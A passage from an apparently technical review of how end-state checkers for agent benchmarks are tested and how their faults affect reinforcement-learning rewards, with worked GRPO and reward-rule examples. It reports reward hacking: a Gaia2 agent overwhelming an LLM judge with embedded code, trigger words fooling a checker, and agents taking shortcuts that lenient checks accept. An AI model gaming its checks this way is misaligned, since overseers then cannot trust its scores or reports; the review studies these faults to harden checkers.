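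The search looks only for high scores without the intended work, so it is unlikely to find a run that cancels order 102 properly and then issues a second refund. A result of zero is therefore weak evidence that the checker catches side effects, and it doesn't show that the repaired checker still accepts correct work. After each repair, the tester should replay the reference solutions and regrade some correct runs that took other routes.

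### Comparing verdicts with people's

Some checker mistakes appear only when people review real runs and judge for themselves whether the agent did the job, as the reviewers in Dong and colleagues' audit did for failed runs. This takes the most effort, but it can reveal correct outcomes that the checker's author never considered.

Reviewers should sample passes as well as fails. Even if they find no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen passes, the true error rate *p* could, at 95% confidence, be as high as the value that satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. This limit is about 5% for 60 passes and 1% for 300.

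Reviewers can save time by comparing state diffs first. Of the 13 passing runs that Abrich regraded, 12 made the same changes as the reference solution, so only one needed a closer look.

Testing a checker requires good records of the agent's runs. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* compares published scores with the stored evidence from those runs. When the evidence doesn't show whether a run succeeded, the paper reports a range instead of a single score.

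| Benchmark | Published score | Score the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| τ³-retail | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% |
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% |

AndroidWorld's range is wide because the evidence left half the results undecided, mainly because the final state wasn't saved. For τ³-retail, the evidence was nearly complete and showed that the checker had accepted runs with failed actions or inconsistent data. Saving the final data with every run makes this kind of review possible later.

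Testers should repeat all these tests whenever the application, the tasks or the checker changes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re set up continuous testing for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they fixed these, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of the 19 agents barely changed. The defects had affected estimates of each agent's success rate more than comparisons between agents.

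## What happens when an end-state check becomes a training reward?

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task several times, a checker grades each attempt, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in the better-graded attempts more likely. The grade is the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this kind of training for agents that work through screens. It describes the usual reward as 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 at every earlier step. Runs last 50 to 200 steps, so the model gets only one grade for all the clicks in a run.

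A benchmark runs a faulty check once per agent, which puts one wrong verdict in that agent's score. Training runs the same check many times, and each wrong verdict changes the model a little. If a method makes eight attempts at each task and goes through the task set 100 times, one faulty check returns 800 verdicts, and a faulty template with three tasks returns 2,400.

Many methods grade an attempt against the other attempts at the same task. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the size of the adjustment depends on the advantage

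A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose an agent tries the lamp task eight times. Five attempts fail and three pass, but one of the three caused two refunds. The mean is 0.375, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.29 and each fail gets −0.77. The run with two refunds gets the same +1.29 as the two clean runs, and training makes all its actions more likely, including the second cancel request. If the check counted refunds, the two clean runs would get +1.73 and the run with two refunds would get −0.58.

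If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A check so lenient that every attempt passes therefore wastes training in the same way as an impossible task.

### Three reward rules on AppWorld

Abrich worked out the reward that three published methods would give for the duplicate payment request that AppWorld's dinner tests accept. Each method's paper reports training on 90 AppWorld tasks. The released training set also has 90 tasks, including the three dinner tasks.

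- CANOPY, the method in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), pays 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with it topped the AppWorld leaderboard at the time of submission.
- *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pays the fraction of tests that pass.
- ProCredit, by Ma and colleagues (2026), pays the all-tests reward plus a progress term, which is proportional to the change in the share of initially failing tests that pass.

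Let n be the number of tests and k the number that pass at the end. Let f be the number that failed before the agent did anything, and g the number of those that pass at the end. Over a whole run, the rules come to:

```
CANOPY:              R = 1 if k = n, otherwise 0
Entropy-Preserving:  R = k / n
ProCredit:           R = (1 if k = n, otherwise 0) + c * g / f
```

Here c is a constant that sets the weight of progress. Suppose a version of the dinner task has five tests. Three check that nobody has edited an old request, deleted one, or changed an unrelated table, and these pass at the start. The other two check that a new request exists and that the new requests match the expected shares by receiver, so they fail until the agent acts.

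| Run | Tests passed | All tests | Fraction | All tests plus progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sends two of the three requests | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5c |
| Sends all three | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 + c |
| Sends all three, one of them twice | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 + c |
| Same duplicate, with a sixth test that counts requests | 5 of 6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.67c |

The duplicate earns the maximum under every rule because each rule depends only on the test verdicts, and the duplicate passes the same tests as the correct run. The repair would matter less under the fraction rule, where a duplicate would still earn 0.83 (last row). A developer who uses the fraction rule might want to give the count test extra weight.

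The reward is therefore the same with or without the duplicate. Abrich concludes that training wouldn't correct a model that already sends duplicates, for example because it retries, and wouldn't push a model towards sending them. Abrich derived this from the formulas and didn't train a model. The conclusion assumes that sending a request twice doesn't change the chance of passing. In an app that sometimes loses requests, an agent that sends everything twice would pass more often than one that sends everything once, and all three rules would then favor the duplicates.

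The song-queue template, the other one with a missing count, is in AppWorld's development set. The entropy-preserving method keeps the saved version of the model that scores highest on that set. The faulty song tests therefore never change the model's weights, but they can affect which version the researchers keep.

The gap in WorkArena's checks may also have affected training. Abrich reports that Vattikonda and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 24 WorkArena tasks, including the incident form, without stating whether the reward came from a check after every step. Even if it did, a run that filled in an unrequested text field last would probably have earned full reward.

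### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

Some wrong rewards do surprisingly little harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed a simplified model of GRPO in which the checker makes mistakes at random. They define J as the share of correct answers that the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. A checker that passes 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. If p is the model's probability of giving a wrong answer, then

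dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. When J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and a lower J only makes this take longer. When J is zero the model learns nothing, and when J is negative the wrong answers take over. Experiments with a small model that wrote Python code, with randomly flipped verdicts, showed the same change of direction at J = 0.

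This makes false negatives less worrying. The rule-based web checkers in *AgentRewardBench* passed only 56% of the runs that experts called successful, but they passed few of the failures, so their J is well above zero.

Real training runs are finite, though, and noise can still reduce accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that in Rad's coding experiments a model trained at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most of the mistakes were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong passes, compared with 20.8 for the model with clean rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small models on school mathematics with injected noise to test whether more computing power closes such gaps. The accuracy gap persisted even with many more attempts per problem. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In one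 study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the verdicts flipped on 40% of questions, against 76% with clean verdicts, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

The larger problem is that an end-state check's mistakes are systematic, not random. AppWorld's dinner tests, for example, pass the duplicate every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a deliberately faulty checker.

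When a checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. One checker accepted answers that were close to the right number, and by about step 50 nearly every attempt earned a reward. This left the model little to learn from, and its true accuracy stopped improving.

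In two other experiments, the checker passed any answer that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker, leveled off at 64.3% with the trigger word "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% with "python". The trigger words also changed how the models answered. With "Certainly", the model opened politely and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output, and lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

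The harm depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. When the "python" fault fired only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. A low initial error rate did not prevent harm, because a fault the model rarely triggers at first can become common during training.

Some systematic wrong passes stay harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the original tests of a programming benchmark, which accept the same wrong programs every time. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on held-out tests almost unchanged, and that the problem didn't grow over 800 training steps.

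By this reasoning, a check that ignores a side effect is probably less dangerous in training than one that accepts a shortcut. An agent that cancels the lamp order twice earns no more than one that cancels it once. But an agent that often gets stuck on the customer's cancellation form earns more on average by setting the status on the staff page, so a status-only check would teach it to use that page.

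Side effects could still become a habit. In Rad's model, when several kinds of answer earn equal rewards, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. If this carries over to agents, an agent that usually sends one payment request would stop sending occasional duplicates, and an agent that usually sends two would always send two. The model is highly simplified, and no experiment has tested this prediction on agents.

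### What happened when agents trained on faulty checks

There is less evidence from agents, but it supports the same conclusion. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark with simulated environments, used its checker as a reward. The checker combined programmed rules with a language model that judged free text. On search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into the text it submitted, which overwhelmed the judge and earned passes. Adding a general check of writing style stopped this. The agent exploited the language model, and an exact comparison of saved rows wouldn't have had that weakness.

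*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares an agent trained on a selected set of command-line environments with one trained on 3,500 environments picked at random from a public collection. The agent trained on the random set scored lower on average across four benchmarks. Some environments in that collection rewarded agents that had found leaked answers, and others rejected correct work because the reference answer was wrong. The selected environments may have differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the checks.

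Abrich also reports an anonymous 2026 study, *Dose–Response of Verifier Flaws in Synthetic Agentic RL Environments*, in which making the checks too permissive on half of the training tasks lowered the agent's true capability by 7 points. This is probably the most relevant number available, because the researchers changed the checks deliberately and measured the result without using the faulty checks.

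Reward faults may also have effects beyond the tasks where they occur. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied environments that a developer uses to train real models. According to Abrich's summary, the models learned to exploit the reward once they knew how. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) says that environments open to such exploits contribute disproportionately to misalignment in language models. That concern applies mainly to shortcuts that an agent takes to get a pass. An accidental second payment request is different, and nobody has shown that rewarding it makes a model worse in general.

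The closest experiment with websites concerns the sites and tasks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 websites with a language model and found that only 48.6% of the tasks were possible to complete. The rest had faults such as missing buttons or broken links. After an automatic repair process, 94.8% were possible. The same small model learned much better when trained on the repaired sites than on the raw ones. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 58.7% with the full repair process and 38.5% without the step that tests whether each task is possible.

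Their reward also includes a small penalty for every step. This would make a duplicate payment request score lower than a single one, since the duplicate takes an extra step. It would also make shortcuts such as the staff page more attractive, so it can't replace counting the rows.

No study has yet trained one agent on a benchmark's end-state check as released and another on a repaired version of it. Abrich proposes this experiment for AppWorld, giving both agents the same amount of computing and counting duplicate writes during training. Gupta and Joshi write that no training studies of checks for agents exist. That claim seems slightly too strong given the Gaia2 and terminal-agent results, but those experiments don't isolate the effect of an end-state check.

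### Where the training sites come from

A typical benchmark has a few dozen to a few hundred handwritten tasks, which reinforcement learning uses up quickly, according to the blog post *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*. Several groups therefore use language models to build the clones. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 generated environments with databases, for agents that call functions.

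*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents VeriEnv, in which a coding agent running GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a real website and writes a working copy, with its own database and a small programming library for reading the data. The agent then clicks through the copy and fixes the bugs it finds. Each site took an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 to build. VeriEnv produced 149 sites and 7,400 tasks.

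Each task comes with a short program. On a copy of an apartment-rental site, one task asks for the first listing in Columbus, Ohio, when results are sorted by price. The program requests that listing through the library, gets "Reed-Hill Apartments" and its price, and uses them as the reference answer.

Four graduate students examined about 30 of these tasks. They found that an agent could carry out 90% of them, but the check gave the right verdict on only 76%. The most common cause of wrong verdicts was a reset that filled the site with different random data, so the reference answer no longer matched the page. Rerunning the program after the reset can fix this.

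Even so, training on these sites helped. On a selection of WebArena tasks, one small model improved from 7.9% to 13.9% and another from 3.0% to 12.7%. Chae and colleagues trained the models to imitate passing runs from 97 sites, rather than using reinforcement learning. With imitation, a faulty run that passes the check becomes an example to copy, whereas a correct run that fails it is only lost. A strict check is therefore safer than a lenient one, as long as enough runs pass.

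*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents 244 sites built from real web addresses, with 12,984 tasks. One part of the system explores the real site and writes the copy. A separate checker, with a fresh context and no permission to edit the code, then compares the copy with evidence recorded from the original. After fine-tuning on runs from these sites, a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate rose by 9.9 points on REAL and 13.3 points on WebArena-Verified.

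*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, supplies clones on a large scale but doesn't use end-state checks. It combines recordings of real sites with 2,560 training sites and 44,227 tasks written by Claude Code. The generated sites have no server or database and keep values such as the contents of a shopping cart in the browser's local storage. The reward comes from a language model, GPT-4o, which reads the agent's actions and screenshots and agreed with human graders 88% of the time. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MintAct*, used Weblica's sites to train a later family of Apple models.

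Companies also sell training environments to AI developers. Prolific's *RL environments for agentic AI* describes a typical 2026 environment as a replica of Salesforce, a sandboxed SAP terminal or a simulated contact center. Turing's *Agentic Environments* advertises tasks with deliberate decoys, such as a blank file named `Q1_Pipeline.xlsx` on a desktop that also holds `Q1_Pipeline_DRAFT.xlsx`. At Turing, an automated critic reviews the material before a subject expert does. Both descriptions come from sellers, so they are not independent evidence of quality. Latent Space's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, a practitioner's account, describes environments that throw random errors, fail under light load or contain plainly broken code, all of which feed bad data into training.

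### When one model writes the site, the task and the check

Suppose the coding model that builds the apartment site stores prices as text. Sorting by price then puts "1,050" before "900", because the character 1 comes before 9, and the page shows the wrong apartment first. The checking program uses the same library to find the cheapest listing, so its reference answer is also wrong. An agent that reports the top listing earns the reward, while one that notices the mistake and reports the $900 apartment earns nothing, so training teaches the model to trust the broken sort.

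A person who wrote the check separately might look at the prices and catch this. When one model writes everything, the same misunderstanding can appear in the site, the task and the check. A replay of the reference solution would still pass, since it tests only whether the three are consistent.

*WebAnything* gives an idea of how much a builder's own checks miss. Xie and colleagues compared 229 pairs of reports, each with one from the builder and one from the independent checker. The builder's checks had passed in 219 pairs, and the independent checker found discrepancies in 39. Only ten pairs lacked a clean report from the builder, so the builder's checks had passed in at least 29 of those 39 pairs, or at least 13% of the 219. In one case, the builder had approved a site's images and other files, but the checker found broken files and images that still loaded from outside. Xie and colleagues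 could match both reports to exactly the same version of a site in only one of the 39 pairs, so some faults may have appeared between the two reports. The discrepancies also concern how faithfully a site copies its original, not mistakes in the task checks.

Model-written checks have a poor record in software testing too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the correct program.

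A second model can review the first one's work, but it may miss the same errors. In another study from the review, nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Giving the reviewer different evidence probably helps more than using a different model. The independent checker in *WebAnything* works from recordings of the real site, so it can notice errors shared by the copy and its builder.

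Automatically repairing checks is promising for some faults. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, smaller models such as GPT-5.6-Luna rewrote the checks of command-line tasks, and stronger agents then succeeded less often at cheating them. This addresses agents that look for undeserved passes, but it wouldn't necessarily fix the sorting error, where the agent isn't trying to cheat and the reference answer is wrong.

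*Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), from Microsoft Research, describes a system that uses every graded run both as a training signal and as a source of repairs to the site, the tasks and the check. This could correct faults that nobody foresaw, but it could also adapt the check to the agent's habits if the repair process accepts a common error as a valid solution. Running the check on a fixed set of end states with known verdicts, kept out of training and repair, would reveal such a change.

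Training can also make an accurate check less accurate, because the agent's runs change. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model grading answers without a reference rejected 68% of the wrong ones at first, but only 17% once the model writing the answers had become stronger. They recommend measuring a checker's mistakes on the agent's own runs at both the start and the end of training, and tracking a second, more trustworthy score alongside the reward. For a clone with a database, that score could come from a whole-state comparison on a sample of runs. If the reward keeps rising while the second score stalls, the agent is probably learning to do something that the check wrongly accepts.
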